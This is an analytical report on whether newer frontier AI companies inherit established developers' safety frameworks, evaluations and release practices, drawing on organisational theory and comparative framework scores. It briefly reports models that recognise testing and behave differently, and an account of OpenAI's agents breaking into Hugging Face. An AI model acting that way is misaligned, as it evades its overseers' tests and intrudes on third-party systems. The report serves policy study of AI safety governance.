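# Whether new frontier AI developers inherit the safety and deployment practices of established developers

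## Who are the new frontier developers, and which practices could they inherit?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, decide how widely to release them, and publish reports on the results. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic developed most of these practices in the early 2020s, when almost no laws required them. Since 2023, many more companies have set out to build similarly capable models, including xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. These newer companies may follow the earlier three's practices, adopt them only on paper, or develop their own.

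How closely a new company resembles the older ones does not determine how safe it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes the effect of existing safety policies as uncertain. Most AI companies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, although the aviation and nuclear power industries do, and there is no standard outside audit of whether AI companies follow their own rules. A new company could therefore copy every procedure and still release a dangerous model, while one that copied none could do little harm because its models are weak.

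### What counts as the frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. There is no generally agreed exact definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes after listing several. The companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes models within one year of the state of the art on a broad set of standard tests. It also cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose definition requires a model to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

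Under all these definitions, a model leaves the frontier as it ages, and its developer can leave with it. DeepSeek, for example, had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, chose companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute kept DeepSeek in for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily.

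Lawmakers wanted a measure they could count, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. But training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* attributes much recent progress to two things that a count of the main training run misses: reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers after its main training, and extra computing power when the model is used.

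The established developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three that had published a safety framework by May 2024. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to manage such risks, but only these three had already released detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* is dated December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

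A newcomer is a company that began in 2023 or later to build models meant to compete at the frontier. The cutoff is 2023 because that year Anthropic published the first policy that tied test results to release decisions. Before then, a young company could imitate only habits and research papers. The cutoff is rough because xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started some months before the policy came out, and Mistral released its first model the month it was published. None of the four had such a framework to copy when it started, but each had one to copy within its first year.

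Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023, it published the first safety framework, three months before OpenAI published its own. A young company can therefore be the first to adopt a practice, so practices do not necessarily pass from established developers to new ones. These dates do not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, since METR had introduced the idea to the field earlier that year.

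### Four kinds of newcomer

What a company had before it started building frontier models affects which practices it can inherit, and from whom. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot began as new independent companies with no compliance department or earlier product rules, so any safety practice had to come from their founders or from outside. Several of them publish open weights, which means anyone can download a model's parameters, run the model and modify it. Reflection, an American start-up, joined the group when it released an open model in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

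Some new developers are research start-ups with little or no product, which the press calls "neolabs". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 founded over two years. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. In November 2026 Newcomer's *The AI 100*, a ranking of private AI companies, still listed it as a laboratory with no public product. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which has since released a tool for customising models and, in November 2026, a lower-cost model (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Both companies are spin-offs, meaning companies founded by people who left an existing company in the same industry, so their founders had seen an established developer's practices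 from the inside. Organisation scholars use the word "imprinting" for the lasting effect that the people and conditions at an organisation's founding have on it.

Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba were large technology firms long before they competed at the frontier. They already had security teams, lawyers and rules for launching products, so any safety practice they borrow from OpenAI or Anthropic has to fit with these. Amazon and Nvidia have published safety frameworks, but Alibaba has not. Release practices can also vary within one firm. Alibaba, known for releasing open weights, kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

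Meta fits none of these descriptions. It has run an AI research laboratory since 2013 and released large language models before any safety framework existed. In 2025 it rebuilt its AI effort under new leadership. By October 2026 it was releasing frontier models again, the Muse Wonder series, as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. Meta is a newcomer only in the loose sense that its new AI organisation had to decide which practices to keep.

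### From training to release

Pre-training is the main phase of training a new general-purpose model. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Energy reporting starts with electricity use. Suppose a company runs 50,000 chips for 60 days and each draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server. The chips would use 72 million kilowatt-hours, and cooling and other overheads might add a fifth, for a total of about 86 million. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the run would cause roughly 35,000 tonnes of emissions. Outsiders seldom know the number of chips or the length of the run, so they depend on the company to publish either figure or the result. Answering users' requests after release uses more energy for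 as long as the model is in service. Safety frameworks do not cover any of this energy use. The later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements that recur across twelve companies' frameworks, and none concerns energy. The Future of Life Institute lists environmental damage among the harms that its index fails to capture.

After pre-training, the company alternates between refining the model with examples and rewards and testing it. Some tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a weapon or a cyberattack. For biology, testers may compare the model's answers to questions with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task with the model than without it. METR reports that Anthropic used both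 approaches on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers must draw out the model's full ability, because a weak attempt makes it look safer than it is. A newer difficulty, Bengio and colleagues warn, is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

If the imaginary model turns out to give novices real help with a known pathogen, the company compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards under its framework. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Crossing a threshold does not by itself rule out release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a first threshold for identifying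 the dangerous ability and a second for deciding whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to go on. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline, whereas some developers ask only how much risk their model adds to what is already on the market. The Forum concedes that the market comparison can let risk rise gradually, since each release makes the next one look less exceptional.

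On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them, with no human directing it from one stage to the next.

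Outside testers can find problems that a company's own staff missed. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). How useful such tests are depends on how much access the testers get. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, that cover unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The same article attributes the agreements partly to political pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Evaluators' independence also matters, and the Future of Life Institute now asks companies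 about their evaluators' financial and commercial ties to them.

The imaginary company then adds safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, such as encryption and limits on which staff can access them. Others limit what users can do, and these include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering questions and answers, and checking identity for sensitive uses. None is reliable alone, so companies combine them. A company that publishes its weights gives up much of its control over users, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

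After testing the model and preparing safeguards, the company decides whether and how to release it. It can open the model to everyone, start with a small group, offer it only through its own servers, publish the weights, or hold it back. In November 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, PYMNTS reported. Companies usually release a model with a model card, also called a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. The card is often the only evidence outsiders have that the tests took place.

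Monitoring starts once people use the model. The company looks for signs of misuse, closes accounts, fixes safeguards that users have learned to bypass and, increasingly, reports serious incidents to governments. Some of this work begins well before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and public use. A start-up with no product has no release decisions to make or customers to monitor, but it could still adopt the measures for research and internal use.

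### The document, the activity and the power to delay

A newcomer can inherit a practice to three degrees. It can adopt the document, by publishing a framework or model card in the usual form. It can also do the work the document describes, by running the evaluations and watching for misuse. Finally, it can act on that work, by delaying or changing a release when a result is bad.

Documents are the easiest of the three to copy and count, but they are the weakest evidence. They are also written for different readers, including regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices fit two sets of rules (OpenAI, 2026). One is California's SB 53, which places its fullest duties on "large frontier developers", defined by training compute and yearly revenue. The other is the EU's Code of Practice, which developers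 can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A newcomer that publishes something similar may be imitating OpenAI or just responding to the same regulators.

Organisation scholars use the term "decoupling" for cases where a company formally adopts a policy but carries on its daily work without it. A company can also have a practice without a formal policy. Alibaba has no published framework, yet the Future of Life Institute credits it with being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave. xAI has a framework, but the institute found no procedure there that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Counting frameworks would put xAI ahead of Alibaba and leave out both findings.

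Power is the hardest to observe because it shows only when a test goes badly. After the Astra finding, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI halted work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant for deployment and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These are real setbacks for a company in a race, and good evidence that its tests could change its plans. They are weaker evidence that anyone could have forced the pause on unwilling executives. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of executives. The established developers therefore have less of this power to pass on than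 their documents suggest.

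## Why would a new company copy established ones, and why might it not?

Sociologists have long studied why organisations in the same field become similar, and why some do not. Their main theories came from research on schools, hospitals and publishing houses, decades before frontier AI models existed. Each still has implications for how a company such as xAI or Moonshot will behave when its rivals already have safety frameworks.

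### Three pressures to copy

Competition makes firms similar because those with efficient methods survive, and the others copy them or close. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main cause of this similarity. Paradoxically, they argued, people's rational efforts to change their organisations make those organisations more alike, though not necessarily more efficient.

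They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others an organisation depends on, who can make a practice a condition of a licence, a contract or public acceptance. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers cannot tell what works, they copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same training and standards from one employer to the next.

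A company preparing its first frontier model could feel all three pressures. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and a big customer may ask for one before signing a contract. Nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe, so managers can defend adopting OpenAI's thresholds more easily than inventing their own. The people they hire to run dangerous-capability evaluations may have learned the work at Anthropic or METR.

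In a lecture forty years after the paper, also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) set out when the theory applies. Where competition is fierce and rewards performance, competition alone makes organisations alike. Where it is weaker, the three pressures can make them alike, provided that they belong to a well-structured field, meaning a recognised area of activity whose members know of one another. Frontier AI developers compete fiercely, but customers compare their models on price and ability, and hardly any customers can judge how well two companies tested whether their models could help with biological weapons. The theory may therefore explain how developers handle safety even if it explains little about how they train models.

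Powell also listed the objections he would raise if he reviewed the paper today. The pressures can work against one another, for instance when two groups of professionals disagree about good practice. The theory explains little about how an established practice disappears. It also doesn't specify whether an organisation compares itself with the leaders of its field or with its equals. DeepSeek could compare itself with OpenAI or with Moonshot, and would find different practices to copy.

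Similarity is also weak evidence of copying. AI developers may have similar frameworks because they share a regulator, for example. Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers came to treat similarity as the reason practices spread, although the original theory treated it as a possible result.

### Early and late adopters in American hospitals

*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) tested these ideas on total quality management, a method in which staff use data to find and fix faults in their routine work. The study combined a survey with archival records on more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters changed the method to suit themselves and became more efficient. Later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy instead, meaning that others accepted them as properly run.

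Frontier developers may be following the same sequence. The first three wrote their frameworks before a standard form existed. A company writing one in 2026 can work from the elements METR found recurring in other companies' frameworks. If AI companies behave like the hospitals, later frameworks will follow the common form more closely and fit their own company's risks less well.

The comparison is imperfect because a hospital that adopted quality management late was not necessarily new. It could have decades of routines to protect, while a start-up has almost none. It may also be too simple to say that early adopters sought efficiency and late adopters conformed. *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (Kennedy and Fiss, 2009) also studied quality management in US hospitals, and examined how economic and social considerations work together in the decisions of both early and late adopters.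 A new AI developer that publishes a framework for its reputation may still want the framework to work.

### A small model of adoption

If legitimacy matters, a practice becomes more attractive as more companies have it. A model with invented numbers shows what follows. Suppose that a safety practice costs a company 6 units a year. In return, regulators, customers and recruits regard the company as responsible, and this is worth 10 × *s* units, where *s* is the share of its peers that have the practice. When few peers have it, nobody notices its absence. When nearly all do, a company without it stands out. A company that adopts the practice gains

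10*s* − 6

units a year, and a company that does not adopt gains nothing. A newcomer therefore adopts only when 10*s* is greater than 6, which means a share above 60%.

Suppose seven of the ten companies in a field have the practice. An eleventh enters, sees a share of 70% and gains 7 − 6 = 1 by adopting it. The share rises to eight out of eleven, or 73%, which gives the three holdouts even more reason to adopt it. Eventually every company has the practice and each gains 4.

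Now suppose that only five of the ten companies have the practice. The newcomer would lose 1 by adopting it, so it doesn't. The five adopters are also losing, and each one that drops the practice makes it less valuable to the rest, until none of them has it. No company will then restart it alone, because it would lose 6. Full adoption and no adoption are both stable, and the same companies with the same costs can settle at either, depending on the share that has the practice at the start.

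A legal penalty lowers the boundary. Suppose a company without the practice faces an expected fine of 2 units a year, for example a fine of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught. Adopting is then the better choice whenever 10*s* − 6 is greater than −2, so the boundary falls from 60% to 40%. An expected fine of *p* puts the boundary at (6 − *p*) ÷ 10. A field at 50% adoption, which would fall to zero without the fine, now rises to full adoption. A field at 20% still falls to zero, and its companies pay the fines. If none of its peers had adopted the practice, a company would adopt it only if the expected fine were above 6. Once the share has passed 60%, however, lawmakers could repeal the fine and the practice would survive.

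Whether a newcomer adopts a practice also depends on whom it counts as its peers. This is Powell's question about whether newcomers look up at established companies or across at other start-ups. Suppose all three established developers have the practice and two of ten start-ups do. A newcomer that compares itself with the established developers sees 100% adoption and adopts the practice, while one that compares itself with the start-ups sees 20% and does not, even though both face the same costs and the same law.

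The model does not account for how a practice starts, since the first adopter always loses. Some early adopters may benefit directly, as the early hospitals did by becoming more efficient. A developer that expected a practice to save it 7 units' worth of accidents and lawsuits would adopt it even if no other developer did. If enough developers did this, adoption could pass the boundary and the rest could follow.

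### Copying the form only

A company can also publish a safety document without doing the work it describes. Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from what its staff do each day. They argued that many organisations have a given structure because society considers it proper. The structure protects them from charges of negligence and attracts money and support, whether or not it works. A company needs No Smoking signs, for example, even if nobody enforces them. Accountants assign a value to a safety department even when they cannot measure what it contributes.

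The structure can conflict with the work, because general rules often fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources contradict one another. Managers could refuse the rules, admit that they do not match the work, or promise reform, but each of these would reduce the organisation's legitimacy. Decoupling, in which managers keep the structure but let staff work around it, is easier. Managers leave decisions to professionals, state goals vaguely and collect little data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals promise to treat patients, not to cure them. Managers also inspect as little as possible, and accrediting bodies and boards often go along by accepting credentials at face value. Organisations in the same industry therefore look similar in form but vary a good deal in practice.

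Meyer and Rowan did not regard a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work as fraud. Staff who believe in the formal structure often make things work informally, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether organisations with such a gap serve society worse. The gap can also be harmless, as when engineers run careful tests that their company's framework does not mention.

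Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high-school graduates, who are harder to discredit. Frontier developers face both situations, because benchmarks and paying customers soon expose a weak model, while a weak biological evaluation can go unnoticed for years. Managers would probably supervise training more closely than safety testing.

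The adoption model can also cover paper adoption, where a company publishes a document describing a practice but doesn't do the work. If writing the document costs 1 unit, doing the work as well brings the total to 6, and outsiders can't tell whether the work is done, then publishing alone becomes worthwhile once 10% of peers appear to have the practice. Doing the work as well becomes worthwhile at 60%, but publishing alone still yields a larger net gain above that share. At full adoption, the gain is 9 units for publishing alone, compared with 4 for the full practice. Frameworks should therefore spread sooner and further than evaluations.

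Inspection narrows the gap, but occasional checks would change little. If inspectors catch a paper adopter with probability *q*, and any company caught loses all its legitimacy, publishing alone brings an average of 10(1 − *q*) − 1 units at full adoption. This falls below 4 only when *q* is above 50%. In a field where 70% of companies appear to have the practice, inspectors would have to catch more than 71%, because there is less legitimacy to lose.

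Leading organisations try to shape the rules they operate under. Meyer and Rowan observed that carmakers try to influence public opinion and legal standards about what makes a satisfactory car, and that their rivals must then compete under those standards. Similarly, a new AI developer may first meet the established developers' procedures as legal requirements, and could end up following OpenAI's methods without having chosen OpenAI as a model.

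### What founding leaves behind

The theories so far assume that a company keeps responding to its surroundings. Stinchcombe, in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), gave more weight to the surroundings when a company is founded, including laws, institutions, population and relations between social groups. According to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations, *Social Structure & Organizations*, he held that these conditions leave an imprint on new organisations that often persists despite efforts to change it. Each type of organisation therefore reflects the history of the period that produced it.

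An old form of organisation can also survive because it still works. Stinchcombe thought that craft organisation had lasted in the building industry partly because it suits building, and partly because of tradition and vested interests. Only tradition and vested interests are holdovers from the past. Likewise, a developer may keep its founders' approach to safety for ten years simply because it still suits the company.

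A Stanford team looked for founders' imprints on Silicon Valley companies. In 1994 its interviewers visited 100 high-technology firms that were less than ten years old and had at least ten employees, Stanford University News Service reported at the time. The team added 75 firms in 1995 and later went back to both groups, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan used the interviews to work out what model of employment each firm's founders had in mind.

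The models differed in what tied employees to the firm, how managers coordinated and controlled work, and how the firm chose people. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* describes five blueprints that the researchers derived from these dimensions: commitment, engineering, star, bureaucracy and autocracy. A firm on the star model, for instance, recruited exceptional people and gave them a lot of freedom, while an autocratic firm relied on close supervision.

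Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported on a study that followed more than 150 firms for about a decade. Firms that changed their founders' model were three times as likely to fail as firms that kept it, and their long-term stock valuations were nearly six times lower. Changing the model did more damage than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider.

These numbers measure the losses that follow a change of model, not how long models last. They do suggest that founders' models would seem durable both because managers who expect such losses leave the model alone and because firms that change it disappear more often, so most survivors are firms that kept it. Some of the changes may also have been a result of failure rather than its cause, since firms already in trouble are more likely to reorganise.

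Employment practices are also very different from testing for dangerous capabilities. A company can add an evaluation team without changing how it hires and manages everyone else. A review board that can delay a release is harder to add if the founders built the company around speed and small teams, because the board changes who makes decisions. Managers have a reason to keep the board weak because that kind of change is disruptive.

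The start-ups' founders also ignored a practice that almost all older companies had adopted. Only 6.6% of the firms had the formal personnel management of a typical company, and nearly half left the work of a personnel department to employees, according to Benton's *Yes, Silicon Valley, Sometimes You Need More Bureaucracy*. Engineers disliked formal personnel management because it added costs and slowed decisions, and managers could object to a safety review for the same reasons. The firms may well have been copying one another, as a newcomer in the model does when it looks at other start-ups.

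### How a choice hardens into a path

In imprinting, an organisation starts with a finished pattern and repeats it. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) describes a three-phase process in which nobody can foresee the pattern at the start.

In the first phase, an organisation has a wide choice, though its history and habits limit it somewhat. A decision then starts a second phase, in which each repetition makes the next more attractive and the alternatives harder to reach. That decision may be small, or it may be a deliberate strategy, such as Matsushita's agreement with Hollywood studios, which helped its VHS video format defeat Sony's technically better one. The third phase is lock-in, when the organisation repeats the pattern even though a better one exists. A technology can become so locked in that even newcomers have to adopt it, as happened with the QWERTY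 keyboard. In organisations, the three authors expected lock-in to leave some room for variation.

Four kinds of feedback can drive the process. A shared rule, such as driving on the right, becomes more useful as more people follow it. Practices that fit together are worth more when combined. People get better at whatever they repeat. They also choose what they expect others to choose, to end up on the winning side. The adoption model above is a simple case of feedback through other people's choices.

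The whole industry could keep using one kind of safety framework because people already know how to work with it. Suppose regulators learn to read frameworks with capability thresholds, auditors learn to check them and staff learn to write them. A newcomer that instead proposed a numerical limit on risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, would have to explain it to everyone and train its own staff. It would probably use thresholds, even if a numerical limit were safer. It would then closely resemble the established developers and share the weakness of their method.

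Path dependence can also lead a new company away from established developers' practices. A company that releases its first models quickly may attract users who expect frequent releases, and build its teams and computer systems to deliver them. Each fast release would then make it harder to slow down for the next one, even though the founders never decided to put speed before testing.

Some scholars doubt how much the theory of path dependence explains. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) report in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* that the economists Liebowitz and Margolis considered path dependence marginal, and that other critics thought the theory left too little room for deliberate action. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch reply that it covers only certain cases. Their 2009 article set a demanding test. A researcher must identify the rigid practice, a better alternative that the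 organisation cannot pursue, and the feedback that keeps the practice in place. Companies that began in 2023 have had little time to reach lock-in, so most of their habits should still be open to change.

### What the theories predict for AI newcomers

The theories overlap, but a different observation would count against each.

| Explanation | What newcomers should do | What would count against it |
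|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure | Adopt a practice when a law or major customer demands it, and mainly where the demand applies | Companies outside the law's reach adopt it just as early and as fully |
| Mimetic pressure | Copy the developers that seem most successful, above all where nobody knows what works | Newcomers facing the same uncertainty each invent their own practice |
| Normative pressure | Follow the standards of the places where their safety staff trained | Companies with similar staff end up with unrelated practices |
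| Decoupling | Publish similar documents, vary in their daily work and resist inspection | Newcomers invite inspectors in, and the inspectors find that the work matches the documents |
| Imprinting | Keep the founders' approach after laws, rivals and leaders have changed | Newcomers converge within a few years, whatever their founders believed |
| Path dependence | Find a practice harder to change with each repetition | A company switches cheaply after years of repeating it |

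Several of these explanations can apply to one company. A law may push a newcomer into publishing a framework while its staff carry on as before, which would support both coercion and decoupling. Comparing companies helps to separate the explanations. Two companies under the same law but with very different founders offer a test of imprinting, and spin-offs from established developers are useful because their founders bring known habits. Membership of an industry association can make the explanations harder to separate, because it exposes a company to shared professional standards and its rivals' example at the same time.

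The date of adoption is useful evidence too. If a company publishes its framework in the month a legal duty begins, the law is the most likely reason. If it was already running the tests the framework describes a year earlier, the law explains at most why it published the framework.

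## How much of the established developers' practice have newcomers adopted?

Safety frameworks are the easiest part of the established developers' practice to trace, because many companies promised to publish one by a known date. Sixteen companies did so when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's announcement, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company had to state, before the next summit in France in early 2025, what level of risk it would treat as intolerable. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies signed days before that summit, bringing the total to twenty: Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

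### Who kept the Seoul promise

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Besides the three established developers, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine that published after the summit: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI, Magic, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Two others published related documents. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published neither a framework nor a related document: 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now known as Z.ai.

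The nine later frameworks all appeared between May 2024 and March 2025, when METR (2025) counted twelve, including a draft from xAI. METR counted the same twelve companies in December 2025, so no others had published in the nine months since. The nine were published around the French deadline, which seems to explain much of the adoption. Imitation alone would not produce this pattern, because a framework takes little effort to write, and the remaining signatories should have found it awkward to hold out once most had one.

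The holdouts may also have been comparing themselves with other companies. Three of the six are Chinese, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework. A Chinese start-up looking at its strongest domestic rivals would have seen no reason to hurry. Chinese companies did adopt some of the language, however. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's own AI Safety Commitments closely resemble the Seoul ones, including promises to test models for severe threats, be open about what models can do, and set up security teams.

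The number of companies with a published framework barely changed in 2026. Mistral and Z.ai still had none on June 3, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer index, although Z.ai had indicated by December 2025 that it was working on an existential-risk plan. The total in late 2026 is still twelve, unless one of the other four has quietly published a framework. Companies that already had frameworks were more active. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 onwards, and Meta published a fuller second version of its own.

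Mistral may have a framework that it has not published. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, and Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Doing so would satisfy the regulator but would not fulfill the promise made in Seoul to publish a framework.

Younger signatories kept the promise to publish a framework less often. Of the ten founded before 2019, all but IBM and Samsung published one. Of the ten founded in 2019 or later, only Anthropic, Cohere, Magic and xAI did. The result is similar if the dividing line is 2020, with nine of the twelve older companies publishing a framework and three of the eight younger ones. But the older group consists mostly of very large firms with lawyers and compliance departments, and several of the younger companies had neither. Three signatories were founded in 2023, the cutoff for newcomers here. Of these,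 xAI published a framework, while Mistral and 01.AI did not.

### What the later adopters left out

METR first based its list of common elements on the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and later checked whether the other nine companies had the same elements. The table gives the result for each company. The last column is the score, out of 100%, that Stelling and colleagues gave the company's framework using different criteria.

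| Company | METR's elements present (of 9) | Elements missing | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | None | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | None | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | None | 20% |
| G42 | 9 | None | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | None | 21% |
| Microsoft | 9 | None | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting deployment; full elicitation | 11% |
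| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; full elicitation; timing of tests | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment; full elicitation; timing of tests | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; security of weights; conditions for halting development; full elicitation | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | Capability thresholds; conditions for halting deployment and development; full elicitation; timing of tests | 8% |

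The nine later adopters have 62 of a possible 81 elements, or 77%. All nine describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the policy. Only six say when or how often they will test, and five set conditions for halting development. Four (Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) commit to full elicitation, which means trying hard enough to bring out everything a model can do.

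The missing elements are the ones most likely to burden a company, which a commitment to "accountability" rarely does. Suppose a company promises to test whether its model can help with biological weapons but doesn't specify when it will test or how hard it will try to draw out the model's capabilities. It could ask the model a few plain questions a month after release, record a reassuring answer, and still have kept every promise in its framework. The pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, in which organizations adopt formal policies that are only loosely connected to their actual work.

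Some omissions were deliberate. Cohere left out the risk that models might act autonomously or copy themselves because, in its view, studies of those risks lack mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. Cohere and Nvidia both included unlawful discrimination, which the established developers do not treat as a severe risk in their frameworks. xAI and Magic rely more on numerical benchmark scores than most others do. METR's nine elements do not capture any of these differences. The first three companies score nine out of nine because the list came from their own policies, and a later company would get no credit for adding a better practice.

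Company age does not explain the gaps well either. Nvidia and Naver were both founded in the 1990s, and each lacks more of the established developers' practices than xAI or Magic does.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A framework can contain all nine elements and still commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much each company commits to in its framework. They based 65 weighted criteria on risk-management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what it does to reduce risk, and who makes and checks the decisions. Two researchers scored the frameworks, giving less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for "we will", and two more reviewed the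 scores for consistency.

The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational, so a low score shows that a company's framework falls far short of what nuclear operators document, but not that the company is careless.

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% in the study's detailed results, three times the median. (The study's summary gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for one of the four groups.) The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. For instance, only Anthropic describes a post resembling that of a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks score nothing for internal audit. Any newcomer could read Anthropic's policy and create the post, but most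 of the companies that wrote frameworks later did not use the good examples available to them.

The first three companies score 29% on average and the nine later ones 16%. The gap is largest for reducing risk, at 35% against 16%, and smallest for setting an acceptable level of risk, at 23% against 15%, where no company does well. But the two groups overlap, as Google DeepMind, at 20%, scores below G42 and Meta. G42's score needs some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. Without G42, the later companies average about 15%. xAI, the only one of the twelve founded in 2023, ties with Nvidia.

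Later companies improved on the established developers in one respect, risk modelling, which means setting out step by step how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and no other company scored above 29%. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model carries out an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network without human help, and the framework lists the abilities the model would need. Some of the later frameworks match the first three element for element, others contain about half of the elements, and a few have parts that the originals lack. The late-adopting hospitals, by contrast, settled on a standard version.

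All of these scores are based on what the documents say, not on whether companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company can also get credit for a threshold set so high that no model will ever reach it. The study covers Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, before the company weakened its pledge to pause.

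### From documents to tests

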